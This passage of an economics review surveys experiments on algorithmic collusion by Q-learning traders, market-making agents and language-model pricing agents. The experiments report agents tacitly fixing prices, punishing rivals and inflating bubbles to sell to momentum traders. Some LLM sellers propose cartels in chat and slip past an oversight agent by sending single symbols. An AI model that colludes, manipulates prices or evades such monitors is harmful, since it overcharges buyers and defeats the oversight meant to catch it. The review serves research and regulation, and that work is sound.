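| Situation | Intensity of each informed trader | Price impact | Informed traders' joint gain | Noise traders' gain | Market maker's gain |
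|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0 |
| Cartel, price impact fixed | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| Cartel, price impact adjusts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

When the price impact is fixed, the cartel's extra profit comes from the market maker. Once the market maker adjusts, that profit comes from the noise traders instead, and it falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

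### Which objective leads to restraint?

In a single period, two agents that each maximise their own owner's profit will trade with an intensity of 0.71. If they each maximise the owners' combined profit instead, they will reduce this to 0.53, or to 0.50 if the market maker adjusts, without needing threats.

An agent that maximises the trading gains of everyone in the market has no reason to prefer one order to another. Every unit that somebody buys is a unit that somebody else sells, so the gains in every row of the table add up to zero, as they would at any other intensity. A Q-learner with this reward would receive zero after every order, so its trades would depend on its starting values and on how it breaks ties. The agents would have no reason either to take money from noise traders or to avoid doing so. In the product market, by contrast, an agent that maximised wealth at market prices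 chose the cartel outcome.

Partial concern for the other traders doesn't help. Suppose two joint-profit agents also value each dollar of the noise traders' and market maker's gains at θ, the weight that consumers had in the duopoly. Those traders lose exactly what the informed traders win, so each agent maximises

joint profit − θ × joint profit = (1 − θ) × joint profit

When the weight θ is 0.99, every reward is a hundredth of its former size, but the cartel's trades still earn the highest reward. The agents' best choice stays the same until θ reaches 1, when they become indifferent between their options.

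### What a sum of trading gains leaves out

People trade for reasons that don't appear in their trading profits. Suppose the noise traders are a pension fund that buys protection against a fall in the market, and that this protection is worth 0.48 per period to the fund. In competition, the fund loses 0.47 on its trades, so it gains 0.01 overall. Under a cartel with an adjusting market maker, it would lose 0.50, so it would do better not to trade and to bear the risk itself. Trading gains sum to zero either way, but if the fund doesn't trade, nobody shares its risk. Kyle's model leaves out this loss because its noise traders place the same orders however much they lose on them.

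The sum also omits liquidity, meaning how cheaply people can trade in a hurry. When price impact rises from 0.47 to 0.50, every large order becomes more expensive, including those from people who need cash.

Prices also give information to people who don't trade. The price accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the asset's value in the competitive market, but only half under the cartel with an adjusting market maker. A company that uses its share price to judge an investment, or a lender that uses it to judge the company, will therefore make more mistakes under the cartel. The sum of gains and losses from trading doesn't include the effects of these mistakes, or of what the winners do with their money. Total wealth could grow faster if trading moved capital to owners who invest it better.

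A developer who wants agents to count these effects would have to put a value on each of them, which is harder than adding up account balances.

### Can trading programs punish a rival they can't see?

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether selfish agents would collude in a market of this kind. They replaced the two informed traders with Q-learners, each rewarded only for its own trading profit. The programs exchanged no messages and couldn't see each other's orders. Each knew the asset's current value and remembered the previous period's value and price. With 15 possible orders, each program's table had 46,500 cells, compared with 3,375 in Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment.

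Dou and colleagues also added "information-insensitive" investors, who buy when the price falls below its long-run average and sell when it rises above it, regardless of why it moved. Examples are retail investors who trade on price charts and pension funds that hold a hedge until it expires. The market maker in this version tries both to keep its inventory small and to set an accurate price. If there are many information-insensitive investors, it sets the price mainly so that they absorb the other traders' orders.

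In a market with many such investors and little noise, the collusion index averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, because even a full cartel could raise them by only about an eighth.

A program that can't observe its rival's order can still infer something about it from the price. Suppose the asset turned out to be worth more than usual, but the price rose further than it would have if both programs had held back. Either the rival bought too much or the noise traders happened to buy. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that a cartel can survive this uncertainty by using a price trigger, where its members compete for a while whenever the price crosses a threshold. They will sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated, but the threat still deters cheating.

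Dou and colleagues found that the programs had learned something very similar. They tested trained pairs by adding an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against them. When that order was about 0.25% of a program's average order, neither program reacted. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by a similar amount at all three sizes. One period later, both programs were still trading slightly more aggressively than usual.

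In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade too aggressively for one period. That program gained at its rival's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost money. The most convincing evidence came from removing the previous price from the programs' memory. Without it, they could not learn to punish, and the index fell to zero.

The programs learn to punish much as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study did. They compete at first, but become cautious once they learn that an aggressive order leads to an extreme price, and that both programs then trade aggressively and earn little.

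The programs can learn this easily in the low-noise market. By the model's formulas, a program typically orders around 100 units, while the noise traders order about 0.1. The price therefore reveals the two programs' combined order almost exactly, much as the sellers in the duopoly can see each other's output.

Training is also a large obstacle. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, the programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, that is between eight months and about 1,600 years. Training in a simulation would be quicker, but Eschenbaum and colleagues' pricing programs stopped colluding when they faced unfamiliar rivals.

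### How bad luck can make both programs cautious

When Dou and colleagues raised the noise traders' typical order to 100 units, a program could tell little from the price about what its rival had done. They prove that no price trigger can support a cartel when noise is high enough. The trained programs ignored surprise orders, and when the researchers forced one to trade aggressively, its rival didn't respond. But both programs earned more than the competitive profit.

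This happens because bad luck can have a more lasting effect on a Q-learner than good luck. If a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders also buy, the price jumps and the program loses money. It lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops choosing it, so it may never get the later results that would correct the estimate. When an order does well by luck, the program repeats it, and later results bring the estimate back down.

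This asymmetry affects large orders more. In the original Kyle market, suppose v is 1 and the rival orders 0.53 units. An order of 0.71 earns about 0.29 on average, and an order of 0.53 earns about 0.27. But if the noise traders happen to buy one unit, the larger order loses 0.04 while the smaller one still gains 0.02. A program that drops whatever has lost it money will therefore tend to drop the larger order, even though it earns more on average. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. When both programs do it, each faces a less aggressive rival, and both earn more than if they had learned correctly.

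Over-pruning also explains their results in markets with few information-insensitive investors. There the market maker tries harder to infer the asset's value from the orders, so the informed traders have to hide their orders among the noise. The traders then can't infer much about a rival from the price, even when there are few noise orders. The programs never learned to punish cheating in these markets, and Tran and Yu, who re-tested Q-learners in the Kyle market, likewise found that cheating was profitable.

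The two mechanisms respond differently to the same changes. More noise weakens punishment but strengthens over-pruning, so the collusion index falls and then rises as noise increases. Greater patience raises profits in markets where the programs punish, but makes little difference where they over-prune. A program that gives less weight to its latest result is less likely to over-prune, because a single loss changes its estimate less.

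Goldstein summarises the results slightly differently in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a 2026 paper for a European Central Bank forum. He says the programs collude when noise is low or high "but not in the middle", whereas the 2025 paper reports profits above the competitive level at every noise level, though lower in the middle. The difference matters little for the two mechanisms, but it makes it less certain that collusion arises almost everywhere.

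The programs' extra profit comes mainly from information-insensitive investors where they punish, and mainly from noise traders where they over-prune. In both cases, prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid.

An owner could try to exploit an over-cautious rival by installing a program that learns more accurately. Dou and colleagues tested this by letting the programs choose how quickly they forgot old results. Both programs could settle on the less accurate settings, even though either would have gained by switching alone. This result is less reassuring than Carissimo and colleagues' finding that owners who choose their settings separately end up close to competition. However, Dou and colleagues left the choice to the programs, which may never discover the profitable switch. An owner who compared programs in a simulation could find it more easily.

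### Is this just how markets work?

Fortune (2025) reported that the programs had engaged in price fixing, although in the model they only place orders and the market maker sets the price. The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected even to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of it and its variants in 44 pages. He argued that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the researchers deny any "agreement, communication, or intent".

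Brown is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and Dou and colleagues say that they are not using the legal one. They call an outcome collusive if the traders together earn more than they would in competition, and each could gain for a while at the others' expense by trading differently. An economist can check both conditions without knowing what anybody intended.

The collusion index measures only restraint beyond what is normal in a competitive market. Informed traders ordinarily hold back because their own orders move the price against them, and the competitive intensity of 0.71 already includes this caution. In the low-noise market, the extra restraint disappeared when the programs could no longer remember the last price. A trader worried only about its own price impact would not need to remember it.

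Brown's objection is stronger against over-pruning. Like a nervous human trader, a program that avoids large orders because they once lost money would do so whatever its rival did. Dou and colleagues' definition of collusion covers this case, but Calvano and colleagues would call it spurious collusion. An authority would be punishing the owners for using software that learns badly. It might still want to act, because noise traders lose money because of the programs' caution, whether or not it counts as collusion.

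Goldstein uses the same results to argue that regulation may need to change, because programs can collude without leaving the evidence of communication or intent that authorities look for. He also says that experiments on programs largely avoid the usual doubts about whether laboratory results apply to real markets, because being in an experiment doesn't change how a program behaves. But the results may still not apply, because real trading firms may use different software, face more rivals and retrain more often. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms.

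### Creating a bubble together

Informed traders can also cooperate without holding back. In a second project, Dou, Goldstein and Ji study a market that includes momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising and sell because it is falling. Goldstein says the trading programs react to good news by buying together until the price exceeds the asset's value. The momentum traders then buy too, and the programs sell to them before the price falls back.

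Suppose two agents buy 100 units of an asset, worth 10 each, at an average price of 11. Momentum traders see the price rise and buy the units from the agents at an average of 13. The price then returns to 10. The agents have gained 200 and the people who sold to them have gained 100, all from the momentum traders, who have lost 300.

An agent that maximised everyone's final trading gains would be indifferent to this scheme, since the gains add up to zero. But if the developer measured wealth at current prices while the bubble lasted, the agent would have a reason to create the bubble and never let the price fall. For example, if investors hold 1,000 units and the price peaks at 14, their recorded wealth has risen by 4,000.

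This kind of cooperation is harder for selfish agents than simple restraint. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble exists, each agent is tempted to abandon the joint plan and sell before the others do. If an agent spoils the plan so that no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish it.

Basic Q-learners only react to their current situation. The researchers gave the programs a planning component that anticipates how today's trades will change later situations. When momentum traders reacted strongly to price changes, these programs learned to create and unwind bubbles together without exchanging messages, using a more complicated version of the price trigger. This made prices considerably more volatile.

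These results also bear on Brown's objection. One can defend cautious trading as ordinary, but traders who push a price away from an asset's value to sell to their followers are doing what regulators have long called manipulation. One can still object that no one agreed to anything, but that defence is weaker here because a trader can manipulate a price alone.

### What happens when market makers want to hurt each other?

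The agents that compete or collude can also be market makers. A market maker buys slightly below the going price and sells slightly above it, and other traders pay the difference, called the spread. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025) varied what such agents were rewarded for. In their simulation, the going price moves at random and the agents can't influence it. Orders arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on the spread, and the agent that quotes closer to the going price receives more of them.

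Two agents, called A and B1, were selfish. Each received its own profit minus a penalty for holding a large inventory. A third agent was purely hostile and received the negative of its rival's reward, with no direct reward for its own profit. A fourth, the hybrid, chose a number ω between 0 and 1 along with its quotes and received

ω × own reward − (1 − ω) × rival's reward − c × (ω − 0.5)²

where c is the size of a penalty that discourages extreme values of ω. At ω = 1 the hybrid serves only its owner, apart from the penalty, and at ω = 0 it only tries to harm its rival. Dividing by ω turns the first two terms into own reward − ((1 − ω)/ω) × rival's reward, so the hybrid's rival weight w is −(1 − ω)/ω.

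| Agents in the market | Profits | Shares of trades | Average spread quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 alone | 437 | nearly all | 4.19 |
| B1 and another B1 | 219 and 223 | 50% and 50% | 4.24 |
| B1 and hybrid | 215 and 219 | 47% and 53% | 4.28 |
| B1 and hostile | 105 and 234 | 24% and 76% | 3.65 |
| A and B1 | 193 and 275 | 37% and 63% | 4.62 |
| A and hybrid | 172 and 285 | 33% and 67% | 4.63 |
| A and hostile | 81 and 261 | 16% and 84% | 4.01 |

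The hybrid settled on an ω of about 0.70 against both rivals, which is a rival weight of roughly −0.43. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards self-interest. A simpler explanation is that, in the formula, raising ω both increases the weight on the hybrid's own reward and reduces the amount it loses when its rival does well. The best ω is therefore above 0.5 whenever the two agents' combined reward is positive, and the size of the penalty determines how far above. The negative rival weight made little difference in practice, since B1 earned almost the same against the hybrid as against a copy of itself.

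The hostile agent had a much larger effect. It quoted narrow spreads to take trades from its rival and earned more than the rival in both pairings. An owner facing B1 would have earned about as much with the hostile agent (234) as with another B1 (223). This fits the earlier result that an owner can profit from an agent with a negative rival weight, although here that didn't require the rival to learn anything.

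Wang and colleagues warn that such hostility can reduce the total value the agents create, since the joint profit of B1 and its rival fell from 442 to 338. But that total leaves out the traders who pay the spread. They paid an average spread, weighted by each agent's share of trades, of about 4.2 when they faced two copies of B1 and about 3.3 when one of the two was hostile. The market makers' joint profit fell by about the same proportion, so the lost profit went to the other traders. In the refinery auction, however, hostile agents wasted permits and destroyed value.

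Wang and colleagues find no evidence of collusion between the selfish agents. They suggest this is because the agents couldn't influence the going price, but the agents could still have colluded on the spread. The design gave them little chance to learn to do so. Only one agent learned at a time, while its rival kept to a fixed strategy and so couldn't start to punish it. The agents also couldn't observe each other's quotes. And without a competitive benchmark, we can't tell whether their spread of 4.24 is high or low. The experiment is better evidence about hostile rewards than about whether selfish market makers collude.

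None of the agents valued its rival's profit positively, but the model's rules imply that two agents maximising their joint profit would earn most by both quoting the widest spread the simulation allows, because the same number of orders arrives at any spread. An agent that maximised everyone's trading gains, including those of the people who pay the spread, would have no reason to prefer a narrow spread to a wide one.

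## How do language-model agents set prices when told to maximise profit?

Language-model agents might charge high prices almost at once, because they don't have to discover them by trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), using Calvano and colleagues' market. A version released in March 2026 adds a newer model.

### The same goal in different words

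Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price is about 1.92, as before. The agents aren't told the demand formula or that their rival is software. Each period, an agent's prompt includes both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profit. The model has no memory between periods, so it writes down its plans and insights, which are included in the next prompt. The agents can't send each other messages.

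Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both begin by telling the agent that its top priority is to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run", and both tell it to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what follows:

- The "profit prompt" repeats the goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The "undercutting prompt" suggests "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and points out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also tells the agent to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other would earn more.

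Each prompt had 21 runs. With the undercutting prompt, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and cartel prices. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher and sometimes exceeded the cartel price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the cartel level.

Buyers are worse off even with the undercutting prompt. Under the model's demand formula, consumer surplus is about 28% lower when both sellers charge 1.69 than when they charge the competitive price.

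Both prompts tell the agent to serve its own user, so the experiment tests the effect of wording, not of whose wealth the agent maximises. The extra information in the undercutting prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and all 20 answers for each prompt were yes.

A similar effect appeared in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competing bidders should both bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. Two bidders that always bid zero would each earn 50%.

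### How robust are the high prices?

The table shows average prices and profits per seller in the last 50 periods. Fish and colleagues multiply all quantities by 100, so the competitive profit of 0.223 becomes 22.3.

| Agents | Runs | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | – | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 21 | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers early profit | 12 | 1.69 | 28.3 |
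| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Cartel benchmark | – | 1.92 | 33.7 |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, still charged well above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues describe its average price as about halfway from the competitive level to the cartel level, but the average of 1.79 is about 70% of the way. The median of 1.72 is closer to halfway.

For the third row, Fish and colleagues tested patience by telling agents that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Prices barely changed, but this is a weak test because the wording is compatible with a discount factor of 0.99, at which a cartel is easy to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patience did matter when the researchers specified a discount factor. Patient agents settled about 22% above the competitive price, while short-sighted ones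 priced competitively. However, pairing language models with Q-learners prevented sustained coordination.

High prices also depend on how an owner sets up the agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports prices ranging from near the monopoly level down to the one-shot equilibrium. In the set-ups that reached the equilibrium, agents received a summary of past prices and could see the rival's price. This is surprising because, in the standard theory, sellers need to see each other's prices to punish cheating.

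An owner can't find out whether a model will collude just by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no and called such price-setting illegal and unethical. That may be true when a prompt explicitly asks for a cartel, but neither of the prompts they gave their pricing agents did.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

One possible explanation for the high prices is that the agents were trying to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the plans in the agents' notes into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. They used a measure of similarity in meaning to classify 221 of these as being about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

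An agent might write such a sentence without acting on it. To check, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. Across 3,024 trials, the average price rose by 0.039. When the replacement text advised undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Both tests erased the insights, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

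This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, but the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and cartel prices. Few of the original notes mentioned price wars. Fish and colleagues note that the warning had a smaller effect on agents with the profit prompt, perhaps because that prompt already made them cautious.

Fish and colleagues also checked the price records for signs that sellers punished rivals' price cuts. When one seller's price was 10 cents lower, a rival with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, after allowing for the rival's own previous price. A rival with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.2 cents less. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

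But competitive sellers also respond to each other's prices. Tran and Yu calculate that in this market, a seller maximising only its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut with a cut 29 to 44% as large. They also told an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to ignore future profits, which left it no reason to punish a rival. Its prices followed the rival's past prices more closely than the agents' prices did in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

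### When software rewrites the prompt

Owners may not write these prompts themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two agents sell competing products. Each saw the other's prices, but not its costs, sales or profits. The agents started with no extra instruction. After each round of trading, another language model read both sellers' full records and notes, then revised the prompt with new strategic advice for both to use. Tian forbade this model to turn the advice into a secret channel between the agents.

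With the original prompts, prices were already above the competitive level but unstable. After three rounds of revision, prices were steadier, the sellers shared the profit more evenly, and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The revised prompts advised stable price differences and told the agents to avoid identical prices. The agents behaved similarly in new markets with different demand, so the advice did more than list prices that had worked in training.

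Total profit didn't change significantly. The move towards monopoly profits was significant after the third round (p = 0.03), but this is modest evidence when there are several rounds to compare. Tian therefore shows that revised prompts can make collusion more stable, but not that they make it more profitable overall.

The design also favoured cooperation. The model that revised the prompt was given both sellers' records and had to give both the same advice, so it couldn't teach one to exploit the other. An owner who revised a prompt based only on its own profits might find that undercutting works better. The experiment is therefore closer to owners sharing a supplier than to owners choosing their agents separately.

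### Forcing one agent to cheat

None of these experiments directly tests whether a rival would punish a price cut. Calvano and colleagues tested this with trained Q-learners by forcing one to cut its price. Language models are harder to test because the same model may choose a different price the next time by chance.

Tran and Yu solve this by comparing two copies of the same market:

1. They pause a running market and copy it, including the agents' histories and notes and the random numbers that will influence their later answers.
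2. In one copy they force a seller to change its price for one period, either by cutting it 10% or by choosing the price that earns most in that period. The other copy continues unchanged.
3. They let both copies run for several more periods and compare the rival's prices and the cheating seller's profit.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and, in one copy, one seller is made to cut its price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in that copy but still charges 1.81 in the other, it has matched the whole cut, so its response is 1.

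Tran and Yu say that sellers enforce a high price if a rival responds to a price cut more strongly than a seller that only maximises its current profit would, and if the cut is unprofitable. The reason for the response doesn't matter, so an agent that just copies its rival's last price can enforce a cartel.

The test was first checked on agents known to punish price cuts. Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and a language model told to punish responded with one 1.72 times as large. In both cases, the agent that cut its price first lost money by doing so.

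Of nine language models that set prices with only a prompt and no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched a 10% cut in full, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller maximising its current profit. The effect on the cheating seller's profit was too noisy to measure, so GPT-5.2 is classed as punishing based only on the size of its response.

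GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. Its profit averaged 1.14 times the competitive level, and the excess could be due to chance. In Fish and colleagues' 21 longer runs, which also used the profit prompt, profit averaged 1.22 times the competitive level. Results varied so widely between runs that the two averages don't conflict.

The test could miss some punishments, because an agent might ignore a one-period price cut but respond if the rival kept its price low. Tran and Yu also didn't test GPT-4, so they haven't ruled out punishment in Fish and colleagues' main experiment. The only commercial model they tested in the pricing market rarely punished price cuts, but other companies' best models may behave differently.

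### Fixed rules that look like a cartel

If the other agents weren't punishing anyone, something else made some of their prices so high. To find out what, Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost in the market by ten. This is like switching from dollars to dimes, so a seller that understood the market would multiply its price by ten and the collusion index would stay the same.

For Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the index (measured on price) fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the prompt used larger numbers. The agents then appeared to have settled almost exactly on the cartel price, but they were mostly responding to the size of the numbers. Using larger numbers also changed six of the seven indices that Tran and Yu measured with their own prompt.

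A similar problem appeared in the Kyle market, where informed traders should place larger orders when noise traders are more active. When noise trading quadrupled, Qwen3-8B should have ordered four times as much for the same difference in value, but it raised its orders by only 16%. The index therefore rose from −5.10, which indicates far more aggressive trading than under competition, to 1.37, which indicates more cautious trading than in a cartel. None of the prompted traders punished a rival unless instructed to, and none earned significantly more than in competition.

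The agents' written responses didn't reliably predict retaliation either. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its pricing responses and did retaliate. The open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated.

### Learning to match a cheat

Tran and Yu also trained language models using the models' own profits as the reward. They used GRPO, a method that collects several attempts at the same game and makes the model more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the group average. GRPO can only reinforce choices that the model tries. The main experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and varied the rival it faced in training.

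Training against copies of itself, the model learned to charge 1.50, close to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. When all prices were ten times larger, it kept its markup at 0.50, although the competitive markup was 4.73.

The model learned to keep prices high against a rival that always copied the model's last price, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Undercutting gained customers for one period, but then the rival matched the cut. The model didn't learn to punish a rival's price cuts, because this rival never cut its price first.

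A third rival normally charged the cartel price but cut it by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. The model could stop the cuts for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant charging at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's cut price. Starting a price war after every cut would have earned about 5% more than matching the cuts, but the models almost never did so. In nine training runs, each model started a price war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut.

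Instead, the models learned to match the rival's price cuts. This did not stop the cheating, but it was immediately profitable because the rival returned to the cartel price in the next period whether or not anyone responded.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In seven of the nine pairs, both sellers charged 2.00, slightly above the cartel price, and matched each other's cuts. In four of these seven, a 10% cut lost money for the seller that made it, so learning to exploit a cheat had taught the agents to enforce a cartel. In the other three, the same cut was still profitable. The remaining two pairs undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below.

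Even the successful enforcement was weak. Suppose a seller cuts its price by 10% for one period and its rival copies the cut in the next. The seller first gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit and then loses 0.434. If the two keep copying each other's last price, these gains and losses alternate, so cheating loses money only if

0.395 < 0.434 × δ, which means δ > 0.91.

Grim trigger needs only about 0.40. Matching also fails to deter small price cuts. A 5% cut from 2.00 brings the price to 1.90, close to the cartel price, so it raises profit even if the rival matches it.

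Four successes in nine runs are consistent with a true rate from 14% to 79%, and two of the four successes were narrow. Larger models might learn differently, though untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often. When Tran and Yu forced the model to start a price war in one of every ten responses to a cheat, it learned to start them without being forced. But in most runs it did so only in situations like those in training.

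### One price, several explanations

The table compares copies of the model after each kind of training. The last row describes the first of the nine runs against the cheating rival.

| Rival in training | Price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | No |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Cheating rival | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | No |

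An investigator with only the price records couldn't tell the pairs in the last two rows apart, because both pairs charge 2.00 in almost every period and the records contain no price cuts to study. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, both again charged 2.00, but only the agent that had trained against the cheating rival punished a price cut.

The demand formula implies that buyers' surplus at a price of 2.00 is about 62% lower than at the competitive price. But we can't tell from the price alone how long it would last. If the rival matches price cuts, an owner may lose money by undercutting unless the cut is very small. And if the price comes from a fixed rule about numbers, a more capable model might abandon it even if the market stayed the same.

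Low prices can also be misleading, because agents that charge them may still be ready to punish price cuts. In one run with Qwen3-4B, a larger model, the agents matched price cuts in full even though they charged close to the competitive price and had no collusive price to protect.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given language-model agents an owner-profit goal and a joint-profit goal in the same market. Fish and colleagues' two prompts both concern the user's profit. Their follow-up, *EconEvals* (2025), tests a wider range of models but also has each agent maximise its own profit. The goal in Tran and Yu's trading prompt is "your total profit over all periods", so the total is for one trader.

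The closest experiment is *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which gives models further training on either rational or moral preferences and tests them in Calvano and colleagues' market. The training changes what the agents value, but moral preferences differ from a goal of maximising joint profit. An agent that chose the price that would be best for sellers if they all charged it would set the cartel price, while one that also gave weight to buyers' interests would charge less.

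A direct test could give two pairs of agents prompts that differ by only a few words, asking one pair to maximise "your owner's profit" and the other "the combined profit of both owners". Theory predicts that the second pair would charge the cartel price without having to punish anyone. If one seller cut its price from 1.925 to 1.634, a joint-profit rival would lower its own only to 1.850, a drop of about 26% of the first seller's cut. That response is weaker than that of a seller maximising its current profit, and the cut would still raise the profit of the cheating seller's owner.

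Tran and Yu's test would therefore find no enforcement, as it did for the agents that trained against tit-for-tat. A researcher could distinguish selfish agents from joint-profit agents by also instructing them to consider only the current period. Selfish agents that followed this instruction well would move their prices towards 1.47, while joint-profit agents would keep theirs at 1.92.

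## What do language-model agents do when they can talk to their rivals?

Agents that see only each other's prices have to guess why a rival cut its price. If they can also send messages, one agent can propose a price and ask the others to keep to it. Economists call such a message cheap talk because nothing binds the sender to it. A selfish agent still gains by cheating unless its rivals retaliate, so talking may not help a cartel much.

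### Ten traders in a metals market

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all of them language models. Each lot costs a seller $80 and is worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every seller can name an asking price and every buyer a bid. The market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, one lot changes hands at the midpoint of the two prices. Each seller's instructions are to "secure maximum profitability for our company", so its goal is its owner's profit.

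The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could send each other one message per round, and ten in which they couldn't. The prompt didn't suggest any use for the messages. Sellers who could talk set higher asking prices, which became more alike as the session went on. A separate model that read the sellers' private plans, but not their messages, also found more attempts to coordinate in the sessions with messaging.

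Talking doesn't seem to have made the sellers richer, though. The table also includes two other conditions, oversight and pressure from a chief executive. The last column is the sellers' profit divided by the average margin, a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible lots they sold.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated lots sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
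| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Each sale adds $20 to total surplus, whatever the price. By this estimate, messages cut total surplus from about $1,590 to $860, and the buyers' share from about $980 to $410. Most of the loss came from sales that never happened because sellers held out for prices buyers refused to pay.

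With only ten sessions per condition, the difference in profit could be due to chance. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would clear the market. An average of $90.52 is therefore weak evidence of a cartel by itself, and the sellers' behaviour is more informative.

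The choice of model made a modest difference. In a separate test, groups of GPT-4.1 sellers traded at an average of $91.44, compared with $88.63 for groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which conceded more readily to buyers. Mixed groups traded at $89.37 and earned slightly more than either single-model group, though the margins of error overlap.

The pressure came from a message in the prompt, supposedly from the chief executive. It said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's sales and would "decommission" agents that didn't keep healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as more collusion, though they also mention that each seller may simply have become reluctant to lower its price. The second explanation deserves more weight because the message changed the objective. An agent judged on its average price loses nothing by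 turning down a sale at $90, even though the sale would earn its owner $10.

In the oversight condition, another agent read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters if it found blatant collusion. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow to suggest lower asks. Oversight reduced the average price to $86.24 when there was no pressure from the chief executive, but made almost no difference when there was.

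### Price floors and taking turns

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulation that gave thirteen models a similar choice. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could use an optional chat channel. The stated goal, to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session", leaves open whose profit counts, as "total profit" does. One seller running on Claude Opus 4 suggested that the sellers coordinate to "maximize collective profits".

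The prompt also described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks handled by another system. This could easily have led a model to treat obeying the law as someone else's responsibility.

Sellers proposed minimum prices of $25, $70 and $110 in different games, depending on costs and demand. Even with a price floor, the market matches the lowest ask first, so some sellers took turns making the lowest ask. In one game, a GPT-4o seller suggested asking $70 while its partner asked $71, then letting the partner win the next round. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller told the others that they had raised the market price from $66 to $83.

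OpenAI's o3 model reviewed the game records and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was, from 0 to 10. xAI's Grok 4 scored at least 7 in 75% of its games, GPT-4o in 23% and the older Grok 3 in 19%. But o3 was also one of the players, and its scores depend more on what agents wrote than on how much harm they did. A DeepSeek agent received a 10 in a game where one of its proposals was a price floor of $66, only a dollar above cost. The experiment is good evidence that many models will propose a cartel without being asked to, but it doesn't compare their profits with those of agents that couldn't talk.

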